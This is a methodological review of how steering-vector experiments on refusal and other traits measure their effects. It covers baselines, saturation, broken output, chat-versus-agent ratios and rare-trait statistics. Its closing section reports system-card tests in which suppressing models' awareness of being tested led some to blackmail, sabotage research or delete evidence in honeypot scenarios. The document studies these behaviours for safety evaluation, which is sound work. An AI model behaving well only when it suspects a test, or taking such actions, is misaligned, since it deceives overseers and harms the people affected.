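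They call a method standardised if the coefficient determines the behaviour regardless of the prompt, with 0 producing no refusal and 1 producing refusal. Such a method should give the same dose-response curve for harmful and harmless prompts. They tested ten open models on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and harmless ones from Alpaca, and used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

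Affine editing brought the two curves closer together than plain addition did, though in some models no method fully controlled refusal. Marshall and colleagues describe affine editing as nearly perfectly standardised in Llama 3 8B at coefficients of −0.5 and 1.5, but a gap remained at 0 and 1, where the definition requires standardisation. Affine editing also worked on a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. It produced coherent text there with a coefficient of 0, whereas erasing the direction produced strings of random characters.

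The agreement at −0.5 and 1.5 is less impressive because refusal rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. If one group of prompts has log-odds of refusal of 5 and the other 8, their refusal rates are 99.3% and 99.97%, and the curves appear to touch. Near 50%, the same difference of 3 could separate rates of 18% and 82%. A coefficient in the middle of the range, such as 0.5, is therefore a harder test of standardisation than one beyond either end.

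Standardising also changes what the coefficient measures. In plain addition, the coefficient sets the size of the shift, which is the same for every prompt. Affine editing instead treats it as a target, so the shift is a − s, which is zero for a prompt already at the target. The change from baseline then mostly reflects where the prompt started, so the final refusal rate is more useful to report.

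### A threshold of 10 points

Khan and colleagues tested whether a feature's geometry predicts its threshold, which they defined as the smallest dose that raised refusal by 10 points. In most of their Gemma 2 tests, features that pointed in similar directions to many others needed smaller doses. They steered only upwards, so their results don't show how easily the same features reduce refusal.

Some features did not reach 10 points at any dose up to 20. Khan and colleagues treated these as right-censored, meaning they recorded each feature's threshold only as above 20. The term comes from survival analysis, where if a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know only that the patient survived longer than the study.

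Leaving out censored features makes steering look easier than it is. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the mean threshold among features that reached the line was 4.25 at layer 20 and 4.83 at layer 36. But 2 of 75 features were censored at layer 20, compared with 46 of 100 at layer 36. Counting each censored feature as 20, the lowest value it could have, raises the means to about 4.7 and 11.8. Khan and colleagues included censored features in one version of their rank correlations, tied for the highest threshold, but left them out of the regressions.

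Censoring also assumes that a larger dose would eventually work. The equivalent assumption holds in survival studies because every patient eventually dies, but a feature that makes the model's text incoherent by a dose of 20 may have no threshold.

The share of censored features depends on where the line is. For one set of 100 features in the smaller Gemma model, it was 3% with a 5-point threshold, 11% with 10 points and 30% with 20. It also depends on the baseline:

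| Baseline refusal | After a 10-point rise | Change in log-odds | Share of headroom used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2.50 | 10% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.21 | 11% |
| 46% | 56% | 0.40 | 19% |
| 85% | 95% | 1.21 | 67% |
| 95% | impossible | – | – |

Reaching the threshold takes the same increase in log-odds from a baseline of 5% as from 85%, but it uses about a tenth of the headroom at 5% and two thirds at 85%. If the model's response levels off near the top, the threshold is harder to reach from 85%. From a baseline of 46%, the required increase in log-odds is only a third as large. At 95%, every feature is censored, however strong it is.

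This doesn't much affect the ranking of features within one model, since they share a baseline, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable. Khan and colleagues call the larger Gemma model "dramatically more steerable" at layer 20 because only 3% of its features were censored, compared with 12% in the smaller one. They report a baseline only for Qwen3 8B (46%), so readers can't tell how much of the difference between the Gemma models comes from their baselines.

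The keyword classifier is also less reliable at high doses. Khan and colleagues compared it with an independent judge on 160 answers from eight doses, with equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals at each dose. The two agreed on 60% of answers at a dose of 10 and on 50% at 20, which is what a classifier would score if it never detected a refusal. It mislabelled only one non-refusal as a refusal. If each dose had 20 answers, it detected two or three of the ten refusals at a dose of 10 and at most one at 20, compared with about 72% of refusals at lower doses. A feature that needed a dose of 10 or more could therefore have raised refusal without the classifier detecting it, and they would have recorded the feature as censored.

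Missed refusals also lower the ceiling. If the classifier caught 72% of Qwen's refusals, the measured refusal rate could not exceed 72%, so it could rise only 26 points from its baseline of 46%, rather than 54.

### Perfect scores from broken text

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose Steering Target Atoms, a method that builds a vector from selected features of a sparse autoencoder. They tested it on Gemma 2 9B with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safety training. The defence rate, the share of attacks that fail to produce an unsafe answer, was 70.37% without steering. With coefficients from −10 to 10, it ranged from 16.60% to 100%, which they describe as a control range of −53.77 to +29.63 points. An increase of 29.63 points is the largest possible from that baseline, so it gives only a minimum for the vector's strength.

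Negative coefficients at first made the model less safe, as expected, but below −8 the defence rate returned to 100% for both the new method and CAA. Wang and colleagues explain that such strong steering made the model produce repetitive, non-toxic tokens. The fluency score fell from 5.39 without steering to below 3. The defence rate also reached 100% at coefficients above +5, again with a sharp drop in fluency. They recommend coefficients from 0 to 6 as safe, although they report that the upper end of that range already damages the text.

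The results at a coefficient of 1 are better evidence, because fluency stayed at about 5.4. The defence rate on the jailbreaks rose from 70.37% to 95.78%. On RealToxicPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into toxic text, it rose from 97.41% to 99.33%. The gains are 25.4 and 1.9 percentage points, or 2.3 and 1.4 in log-odds. The vector looks 13 times as effective on the jailbreaks only because the rate on RealToxicPrompts was already near its ceiling.

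An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters once text starts to break. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other 30. After strong steering, it refuses 10, gives 5 harmful answers and produces 85 pieces of gibberish:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without harmful content | 70% | 95% |
| Answers that refuse | 70% | 10% |
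| Refusals among coherent answers | 70% | 67% |

The same outputs look like a large gain in safety, a collapse of refusal or almost no change, depending on the score. If all 100 answers were gibberish, the first score would be 100% and the second 0%, and there would be no answers to count for the third.

In one condition of *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, keyword refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the outputs were degenerate. The model complied in only 42.2% of cases, although the refusal rate alone would suggest that it complied in almost all of them.

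Arditi and colleagues guarded against this on harmful prompts by using both a keyword refusal score and a safety score. Gibberish usually contains no refusal phrase and no harmful content, so it gets a low refusal score and a high safety score. If both scores fall, the model is probably giving real answers to harmful requests.

Some scoring rules can push the refusal rate to its ceiling by counting broken output as refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests unsteered models on biology questions, scores replies to its 15 control prompts with a rule-based classifier that counts empty replies as refusals. That makes sense when a provider's filter has blocked the answer, but a steered model that produced nothing would score 100%. A keyword rule would give the same score to a model that repeated "I cannot" until it ran out of tokens.

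Safety judges don't always treat broken text as safe. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), a steered model produced a single fragment followed by blank space, and the judges still gave this output an unsafe rate of 0.43. Collapsed output can therefore move a safety score towards the middle or towards 100%, depending on the judge.

The solution is to count broken text separately. Ding and colleagues distinguish collapse from refusal, and found that some earlier methods had reduced harmful answers mainly by breaking the text. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), the judge must first decide whether an answer is invalid, for example because it repeats a phrase at least four times or is largely unreadable, and only then whether it shows the behaviour. Researchers have to report the share of invalid answers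 next to the refusal rate, because a refusal rate of 95% means little if it covers only the 20 valid answers out of 100.

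## One vector in chat and in agents: when a ratio of effects misleads

Researchers usually choose a steering coefficient by testing it on single chat messages. The same models also work as agents, using tools over several turns to carry out a task, and a coefficient that suits chat may steer too strongly or too weakly there. Pinto's *Present but Rescaled* (2026) compared refusal steering in the two settings and summarised each model by a single ratio of effects. Pinto later replaced that paper with *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, which argues that the ratio changes too much with steering strength to describe a model.

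### Dividing the agent effect by the chat effect

For the earlier study, Pinto built refusal vectors by Arditi and colleagues' method, from the difference in average activations between two sets of 128 prompts. He then gave each model about 200 requests in two forms. One was a plain chat message. The other put the same request inside ReAct, a format in which a model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and observations. The tools were dummies with fixed outputs. He added the same vector with the same coefficient in both settings and calculated a gain ratio:

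T = (change in refusal rate as an agent) / (change in refusal rate in chat)

A ratio of 2 means the vector had twice the effect in the agent setting as in chat. Tan and colleagues' relative steerability is the same kind of ratio, but it compares slopes fitted over a range of coefficients.

Pinto tried to avoid floors by restricting the doses. He looked for doses that changed refusal in chat by 25 to 60 percentage points, and dropped any that pushed refusal to 5% or below. If several doses qualified, he divided the area under the agent curve by the area under the chat curve. Six models had a ratio for steering away from refusal:

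| Model | Doses used | Fall in chat refusal (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80, 88 | 38, 44 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12, 20 | 27, 41 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2 7B | 12 | 35 | 1.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14, 18 | 32, 50 | 1.24 |
| Starling 7B | 6, 7, 8 | 24, 33, 45 | 1.14 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 8, 9, 11 | 44, 47, 58 | 0.43 |

The 95% intervals for Gemma and Qwen2.5 were clearly above 1, and the interval for Yi ran from 0.29 to 0.60. The intervals for the other three models included 1. Pinto concluded that the agent setting amplifies steering in some models and weakens it in others. The later paper corrects his statement that the effect had "no universal sign", because a ratio of 0.43 means a weaker effect, not a reversed one.

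Most of the difference seemed to come from the ReAct (thought-action-observation) format. Pinto added the parts of the agent setting one at a time in Qwen2.5 7B, at a single dose. The ReAct format raised the ratio by 0.375, about as much as the whole agent setting did (0.36). None of the other parts (the agent role, the tool descriptions and the tool results) had a clear effect.

### Headroom inside the ratio

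Three other models had no ratio, which Pinto attributed to ceilings and floors. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the requests without steering, and any coefficient large enough to change that removed all refusal. InternLM2.5 7B refused only 12.1%, so its rate could not fall by the required 25 points. In Qwen2.5 3B, two doses lowered refusal by 39 and 54 points in chat but left it at 5.0% and 1.5% in the agent setting, too low to count.

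The two models had different problems. InternLM had too little headroom for downward steering, whereas Llama had almost as much as possible. In both settings, Llama's refusal rate was still 72% at a dose of 4 and had fallen to zero by a dose of 8, and Pinto tested no doses in between.

Excluding extreme doses does not stop headroom from affecting the ratio at the doses that remain. A separate test in the earlier study, on 300 requests to Qwen2.5 7B, shows this well. Without steering, the model refused 72% of the requests in chat and 61% as an agent. The last two columns subtract the measured falls from those baselines:

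| Coefficient | Fall in chat (points) | Fall as agent (points) | Ratio | Still refused in chat | Still refused as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.3 | 31.3 | 2.54 | about 60% | about 30% |
| 16 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 1.45 | about 39% | about 13% |
| 32 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 0.92 | about 8% | about 2% |

At a coefficient of 32, the ratio makes steering look less effective in the agent setting, yet the agent refused fewer requests than the chat model did. The agent's refusal rate could fall by at most 61 points, and steering removed nearly all of them. A vector that eliminated refusal in both settings would have a ratio of 61/72, or about 0.85, no matter how much more easily it worked on the agent. The paper's headline figure for this test, 1.45, is the ratio at a coefficient of 16.

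However, headroom does not explain why the models' ratios differ. Pinto had predicted that steering would have a larger effect where the agent setting had already lowered refusal, but Yi had the smallest ratio even though the agent setting had lowered its refusal by 52 points. The idea that a lower baseline leaves less refusal to remove fits Yi but not the other models. The agent setting lowered refusal by 32 points in OLMo and 33 in Qwen2 7B before steering, yet their ratios were slightly higher than that of Starling, whose baseline was the same in both settings.

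### Two S-curves and one ratio

An invented example shows how the ratio can cross 1 when the vector is equally strong in both settings. Suppose each unit of the coefficient adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal. The log-odds start at −3 in chat and −1 in the agent setting, so the agent curve is the chat curve moved two units to the left:

| Coefficient | Chat rate | Agent rate | Change in chat (points) | Change as agent (points) | Ratio |
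|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 26.9% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 11.9% | 50.0% | +7.2 | +23.1 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | +22.2 | +46.2 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 95.3% | +68.4 | +68.4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 95.3% | 99.3% | +90.5 | +72.4 | 0.80 |

At low doses the agent is on the steep part of its curve while the chat model is still near the floor. At high doses both approach 100%, so the ratio of the agent's effect to the chat model's approaches the ratio of their headrooms, 73.1/95.3, or 0.77. Dividing the chat effect by the agent effect instead gives a ratio that rises from 0.31 to 1.25. An experimenter would report that the agent setting triples the effect if they tested only a coefficient of 1, but that it reduces the effect by a fifth if they tested only 6.

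The agent setting may also change how much the vector shifts the log-odds of refusal. Bigelow and colleagues' model can be used to test this, because it predicts the agent's steered rate from the agent's own baseline and the log-odds shift measured in chat. For Qwen2.5 7B, Pinto calculated that a coefficient of 16 should lower agent refusal by 32.9 points. Refusal fell by 48.0 points, and the 95% interval for the gap between the predicted and actual falls was 8.7 to 22.0 points. The average baseline therefore doesn't explain the stronger effect, although a different spread of baselines across requests might explain some of it.

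Pinto's corresponding test of steering towards refusal is less convincing. Neither setting produced a refusal in 159 unsteered answers. Steering with a coefficient of 24 raised the refusal rate by 25.2 points in chat and 92.5 points in the agent setting. Pinto assumed the same small baseline for both settings, so the model predicted equal effects, and he treated the gap as decisive evidence against the model. But by the rule of three, zero refusals in 159 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. If the true baselines were 0.03% in chat and 1% in the agent setting, adding 7 to the log-odds in both would raise the rates to about 25% and 92%. A difference in baselines that was undetectable near the floor could therefore produce most of the gap after steering.

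### The midpoint of a fitted curve

In the later study, Pinto measured whole curves and compared their positions along the dose axis. The approach comes from pharmacology, which distinguishes a drug's potency from its efficacy. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice* defines efficacy as the ability to produce a maximum response, and potency by the concentration needed to produce a given response, such as half the maximum. One drug can be more potent than another but have a lower maximum effect.

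The usual way to estimate both is to fit a four-parameter logistic curve. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, which describes software for such fits, gives a general form that reduces to

f(a) = c + (d − c) / (1 + (m/a)^b)

Here f(a) is the response at dose a, for doses above zero. The parameters c and d are the levels at which the curve flattens at very low and very high doses. The steepness is b, with its sign chosen so that the curve goes from c to d as the dose rises when b is positive. The midpoint dose, or EC50, is m. When a = m, the fraction is (d − c)/2, so the response is halfway between c and d. With b = 4, doubling the dose from m takes the response 94% of the way from c to d.

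Pinto measures the shift as the midpoint dose in the agent setting minus the midpoint dose in chat. A negative shift means the agent reached half of its full response at a lower dose than in chat. Models need very different doses, so he also took the logarithm of the ratio of the two midpoints to compare models.

This removes the choice of a single dose but not the influence of the baseline. In the invented example, the lower levels differ, so the halfway point is 52.4% in chat and 63.4% in the agent setting. The curves reach those rates at doses of 3.09 and 1.55, a shift of −1.54, although one curve is the other moved by exactly 2. The doses at which the curves cross 50% do differ by 2. *A design approach for bitopic kinase inhibitors*, a study of drug design, calls the halfway dose a relative measure and the dose at a fixed 50% an absolute one.

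The baseline matters more near the ends of the scale. Raising a behaviour's rate halfway from 95% to 100% takes an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, while raising it halfway from 5% to 100% takes 3.04. The same vector would look about four times as potent from the higher baseline, even though it only halved the few cases that lacked the behaviour. Pinto acknowledges that his midpoint shifts include any difference in baseline.

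Comparing midpoints can also miss a difference in maximum response. *Generation of T cells with reduced off-target cross-reactivities by engineering co-signalling receptors*, a study of immune cells, therefore also reported the dose that activated 15% of the cells. That dose has the same meaning whatever the maximum, and finding it doesn't require the curve to level off. Khan and colleagues' 10-point threshold for refusal has the same advantages, although it is measured from the baseline.

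### Doses that can locate a midpoint

A fit can return a midpoint even when no tested dose lies near it. Pinto therefore required at least five doses in both chat and the agent setting, spanning a factor of four or more, with some on each side of the fitted midpoint. He first ran a small test in chat to find roughly where the response changed, then chose doses around that point for the full experiment.

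The earlier data almost never met this rule. Pinto searched all 349,843 records and found 25 combinations of model, steering direction and layer with a set of doses in both settings. Only one combination, which raised refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, met the rule, and he had already published its midpoints. The doses used for the original ratios were close together, just below saturation. Gemma's two doses, for example, were 10% apart.

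In the agent setting, Llama's data on removing refusal fell one dose short of meeting the rule. Adding a dose of 64 would have met it without helping, since refusal had already reached zero at a dose of 8. The rule ensures that doses lie on both sides of the midpoint, but not that any lie on the steep part between them. It can also exclude good data, such as a finer set of doses that resolved Llama's response to steering towards refusal but spanned too narrow a range to meet the rule.

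The later study also set an upper limit on the dose in each test, because the two settings can give the same results at high doses. The limit was the first dose above the point of greatest difference at which the real vector separated the settings no more than random vectors did. Both midpoints had to lie below this limit. Three tests had no limit because the settings never converged in this way.

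### Results across whole curves

The later study ran eight tests on six models, with 200 requests in each. Six passed the check on the upper limit:

| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Shift (95% interval) | Ratio across doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.013 (0.777 to 1.273) | 0.067 to 1.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more refusal | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.368 (−13.726 to −10.876) | 10.050 to 0.835 |
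| Qwen2.5 7B, less refusal | 17.05 | 6.19 | −10.855 (−15.814 to −4.614) | 2.607 to 0.873 |
| OLMo 2 7B, less refusal | 17.88 | 12.38 | −5.497 (−7.851 to −3.175) | 3.877 to 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, more refusal | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.237 (−1.303 to 0.818) | 2.011 to 0.905 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | not calculated |

In all five tests with a ratio of effects, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For these five models and directions, then, whether the agent setting amplified or weakened the effect depended on the dose. Comparing areas under the curve did not solve the problem. Llama's ratio of areas was 0.966 and its ratio at the highest dose was 1.108, and neither interval included 1.

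The sizes of the shifts in the table can't be compared across models, because the doses are in different units. Relative to the chat dose, Gemma's shift of −886 and Qwen2.5 7B's shift of −12.4 are practically the same, because the dose needed in agents was 62% of the chat dose for Gemma and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Pinto also found that very different shifts can give nearly the same ratio. Llama's ratio was 1.002 at a dose of 9, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratio for raising refusal was 1.040 at a dose of 53. Their intervals overlap, although the Llama agent needed a higher dose than chat and the Qwen agent a much lower one. He found this pair by comparing 80 combinations of doses, nine of which had overlapping intervals, so the pair shows only that such coincidences are possible. Both doses are well past the midpoints, where the responses are levelling off and a ratio near 1 is expected. For Llama, 9 is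 also the dose at which the two settings stopped differing by more than random vectors could explain.

The curves' fitted upper levels differed by no more than 0.013 between settings. When steering lowers refusal, the curve flattens because refusal has reached zero, so this agreement is partly a floor effect and does not prove that the vector can achieve the same effect in both settings. In OLMo, the fitted levels were identical, but the effect achievable while the text stayed usable differed by 0.178 between settings.

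With the wider range of doses, every test gave a ratio for at least some doses. Pinto infers that the three ratios missing from the earlier study were due to the doses he had tested, not the models. His data support this only in part, because he never repeated those three tests. The later study steered Llama and Qwen2.5 3B towards refusal instead of away from it, and did not include InternLM. His explanation is convincing for Llama, since the whole change took place between two tested doses, but it fails for InternLM, because no dose can lower a rate of 12.1% by 25 points. A ratio for InternLM would require different requests or a lower minimum change.

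### Where the midpoint is uncertain

One of the two excluded tests, raising refusal in OLMo, had the largest positive shift in the study, +20.4. Its agent is the one mentioned earlier, whose response was near its maximum at a dose of 30 and gone at 43, after coherence collapsed. At 43, only two of the agent's 200 answers were coherent, and none of the chat answers were. With so few answers, the program could not calculate an uncertainty for that point and defaulted to the smallest one allowed, so the fit gave great weight to two answers. The fitted curve fell as the dose rose, and its midpoint was 37.1, above the dose of 30 at which nearly all the answers had been refusals. Measured by where each curve crossed a fixed level of 0.5, the shift was −3.6. Pinto left the test out because the two methods gave shifts of opposite sign.

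Llama's is the only positive shift that remains. Its interval excludes zero when the fit uses every dose, but includes zero when the fit omits doses at or above the upper limit, a stricter rule that Pinto had also registered in advance. The estimate is positive under both rules, though its size is uncertain. Pinto also calculated that his rules for accepting a test made positive shifts harder to observe than negative ones, so one positive result out of six can't be used to estimate how common positive shifts are.

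Drug researchers check that two curves have the same shape before they compare potencies. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, on testing a cancer drug, calculated a relative potency only after showing that the curves' upper level, height and steepness were equivalent. If the shapes differ, the relative potency depends on the response level at which one compares the curves. Pinto tested whether the shift between the curves was the same at 25% and 75% of the response, and in three of five tests it was not.

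Those three might still pass the drug researchers' check, which uses a logarithmic dose scale. If an agent needed 62% of the chat dose at every level of response, the curves would be parallel on that scale, but the shift in ordinary units would grow with the dose. Llama's estimated shift instead shrank from 1.25 at a tenth of the response to 0.78 at nine tenths. Moving one curve sideways still fitted better than stretching it vertically in all five tests, or in four when the fit left out doses above the limit.

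Using a different S-shaped curve also changed the size of the shift by up to a factor of three, and the four-parameter logistic fitted best in only one of five tests. The sign was much more stable, and for every accepted test in that comparison it was the same in at least 93% of 56 versions of the analysis.

Some agent behaviours do not follow an S-shaped curve. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports the effects of steering five traits in a 35-billion-parameter model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily and then collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate doses made performance worse, and higher doses led to a different but stable pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, more steering made the model ask the user less often, but the model did not take other actions instead. A fitted midpoint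 could describe the rising part of the autonomy and deference curves, but for tool use it would average over two different behaviours.

Pinto also tried to forecast the midpoint shift from the model's sensitivity to the vector, measured before it generated any text. When he predicted the shift for each of four model families from the other three, the forecasts were off by 0.28 dose units on average, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift. But all four shifts were negative, so the sign was easy to predict, and the close fit depended on one particular way of scaling the measurements. He then registered a forecast for a new family before testing it. The forecast failed both criteria he had set, and he reports it as refuted.

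The midpoint has also not yet been shown to work where a ceiling makes the ratio unusable, which was its original appeal. Pinto had hoped to find a model whose midpoint could still be estimated in that situation, but the later study contains no such case. Such a case may be hard to find near a true ceiling. A model that already refuses 97.5% of 200 requests can add only five refusals, so the midpoint of its upward curve would depend on the dose at which the second or third of them appeared.

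## Suppressing traits that the model rarely shows

Safety researchers often want to suppress behaviours that an ordinary chat model almost never shows, such as malice, toxic language or blackmail. If 0.1% of a model's answers are malicious, even a steering vector that removed malice completely would lower the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. To detect an effect, researchers need a very large sample, a model in which they have first strengthened the trait, or a situation where the model already sometimes misbehaves.

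### How many answers suppression needs

Take a vector that divides the odds of a behaviour by four, a shift of about −1.39 in log-odds. It lowers a rate of 50% to 20%, and a rate of 1% to 0.25%. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the vector does nothing. By the normal approximation, each condition then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

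answers, where p₁ is the rate without steering and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Baseline | After the shift | Change (points) | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | −30 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.7% | −7.3 | about 170 |
| 1% | 0.25% | −0.75 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | −0.075 | about 17,000 |
| 1%, steered upwards | 3.9% | +2.9 | about 450 |

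When a trait is rare, detecting suppression from a baseline ten times lower takes about ten times as many answers. Detecting an increase from 1% takes about a quarter as many answers as detecting a decrease from steering of the same strength. The approximation is rough for rare behaviours. At a 1% baseline, 1,700 answers per condition would give about 17 cases without steering and four with it, and an exact test would need closer to 2,000 answers. Most of the safety tests described below used 50 or 100 prompts.

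### Raising a trait in order to suppress it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, a language model wrote opposing system prompts, test questions and a scoring rubric. The trait's vector was a difference between average activations, as in contrastive activation addition. A judge model then scored new answers from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. Adding the evil vector raised the evil score sharply, but subtracting it could hardly lower the score, because the unsteered models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, already scored close to zero.

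One study first strengthened traits in models by fine-tuning, then tested whether steering could suppress them. Some of the training data showed the trait openly, and some had other flaws, such as wrong answers to maths problems. Subtracting the trait's steering vector from these models lowered the trait scores, though large coefficients also reduced general accuracy.

Traits that sound equally bad can have very different baselines. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) uses a similar protocol on Qwen3.6 27B, with 100 answers per trait at each dose. When a reader reran the test, the unsteered model scored 5 out of 100 for psychopathy, 21 for narcissism and 34 for Machiavellianism.

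In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) also steered a model that fine-tuning had damaged. The model showed emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. An honesty vector taken from an aligned model restored honesty in the misaligned one.

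Suppose that fine-tuning raises the rate of misaligned answers from 0.1% to 40%, and that steering lowers it to 24%, a shift of about −0.75 in log-odds. If the same shift applied to the original model, steering would lower its rate from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Confirming this drop directly would take about 40,000 answers per condition.

It is uncertain whether the same shift would apply to the original model. Fine-tuning may raise a trait largely by moving the activations along the same direction as the vector, in which case subtracting the vector partly undoes the training. The original model's rare lapses may have other causes, such as a misread question or an unusual prompt, which the vector might not affect. The test is therefore good evidence that a vector can repair a model damaged by fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it would make the original model safer.

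A hostile prompt can also raise the trait, without changing the model's weights. In their main experiments, Herbster and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B about a mistake it had made in an earlier session and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked. An otherwise identical prompt told it to report truthfully. The difference in honesty scores between the two prompts is the most that steering needs to recover. On 112 test scenarios, steering raised the honesty score under the hostile prompt to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method. This setup is closer to a test of the original model, but it measures resistance to an instruction to deceive, which may differ from a tendency to deceive unprompted.

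Two of their three methods change only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Such a method should do very little in a model that is already honest. The useful test in that case is whether the method leaves good answers alone, which researchers can measure despite the floor effect.

### Toxicity and safety training

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They generally used 250 texts per setting and coefficients from −5 to 5. Sentiment started near neutral, and steering moved it in both directions. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.08 without steering, −0.30 at a coefficient of −1 and 0.20 at +1.

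Subtracting the toxicity vector produced no measurable change. The paper attributes this to a floor effect, since the summaries already contained almost no toxic language. Adding the vector had little effect until the coefficient reached about 2. In the 1B model, the toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.10 at 2. At 2 the text was deteriorating, and stronger steering often produced toxic words repeated in a loop instead of toxic summaries.

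The score was already near the bottom of its scale, which is enough to explain the flat response to downward steering. The flat response to moderate upward steering needs another explanation, because the score had almost its whole range left to rise. Braun and colleagues conclude that safety training counteracts the vector. But a very low baseline could produce much the same curve even if the vector shifted the log-odds normally.

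Their combined tests are relevant here. In Llama 3.2 3B, toxicity rose strongly at moderate coefficients only when they also used a prompt that encouraged it. An invented example shows how this could happen without any special resistance. Suppose the log-odds of toxic text start at −9, and that the prompt and the vector each add 4:

| Condition | Log-odds | Rate of toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −9 | 0.01% |
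| Prompt only | −5 | 0.7% |
| Vector only | −5 | 0.7% |
| Both | −1 | 26.9% |

With 250 summaries, an experimenter would probably see one or two toxic ones under the prompt alone and one or two under the vector alone, and might conclude that neither works. In this account, safety training set the low starting point but did not block the vector. Measuring the probabilities of known toxic words at small doses could help separate the two explanations.

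### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would look safe in testing but might misbehave in use. Some developers therefore steer a model away from recognising tests and count how often it misbehaves. They suppress one behaviour to see whether the rate of another rises from its floor.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes tests on 100 invented "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test, and it took no misaligned actions. Anthropic then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features for ideas such as fiction or suspicious content, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing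 an ordinary conversation.

All 14 reduced the stated awareness. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors and was between 0% and 5% with most of the others. Ten random features, scaled to the same size as the chosen features, produced no misaligned actions. The system card reports steering only in this direction, and making the model more aware could not have reduced misbehaviour below zero.

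When the unsteered rate is 0 of 100, a steered condition needs at least 6 of 100 to differ significantly in an exact test at the 5% level. Rates of 1–5% are therefore too low to establish an effect for any one vector. The highest rates pass the test, but they are the best of 14 attempts, which makes them look stronger than they are. If all ten random features ran on the full set of prompts, they gave no cases in 1,000 runs, so the increases are unlikely to come from disturbance alone. This control is less direct for the four vectors built from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not scale them to a standard size.

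The sampling method makes it harder for the count of bad answers to rise above zero. Anthropic ran these tests at temperature 0, so the model always produced its most probable next token and gave one fixed answer per prompt. A vector could raise the chance of a bad answer from 0.1% to 20% on every prompt, and the count might still be zero because the most probable answer remained harmless. Sampling several answers per prompt at a higher temperature would reveal such a change.

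Results also varied between tests. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always said it was being tested and never misbehaved without steering. With steering, it took misaligned actions in one or a few of the 50. On a test about financial crimes, where the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, misaligned actions stayed at zero with steering. Anthropic takes these results as a sign that the model is genuinely fairly well aligned. They support that view, but samples this small can't rule out misaligned actions in several per cent of cases.

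An earlier version of the model had a slightly higher rate of misaligned actions and reacted more strongly to the same kind of steering. Its higher baseline could explain part of this difference. A shift of 3 in log-odds raises a rate of 0.1% to about 2%, but a rate of 1% to about 17%. The earlier version could therefore look much easier to corrupt even if the vectors shifted the log-odds equally in both versions. Its higher baseline would still make it less safe.

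In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports near-zero rates of misaligned behaviour in every steering condition on three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic applied the vectors at all layers, at about the greatest strength that kept broken output negligible. The control vectors came from pairs of contrasting sentences on unrelated topics, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In longer automated audits, where the model had more opportunities to misbehave, subtracting the "testing versus conversation" vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the control vectors had much smaller effects.

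The flat results don't show how Claude Opus 4.6 would act if it were unaware of being tested. Anthropic used a second model to look for signs of awareness in the activations during the blackmail test. Steering had nearly eliminated explicit mentions of a test, but these signs remained in a fairly large share of runs. Misbehaviour may have stayed near zero because Opus 4.6 is well aligned, because it still recognised the test, or because the vector raised the chance of misbehaviour too little to detect.

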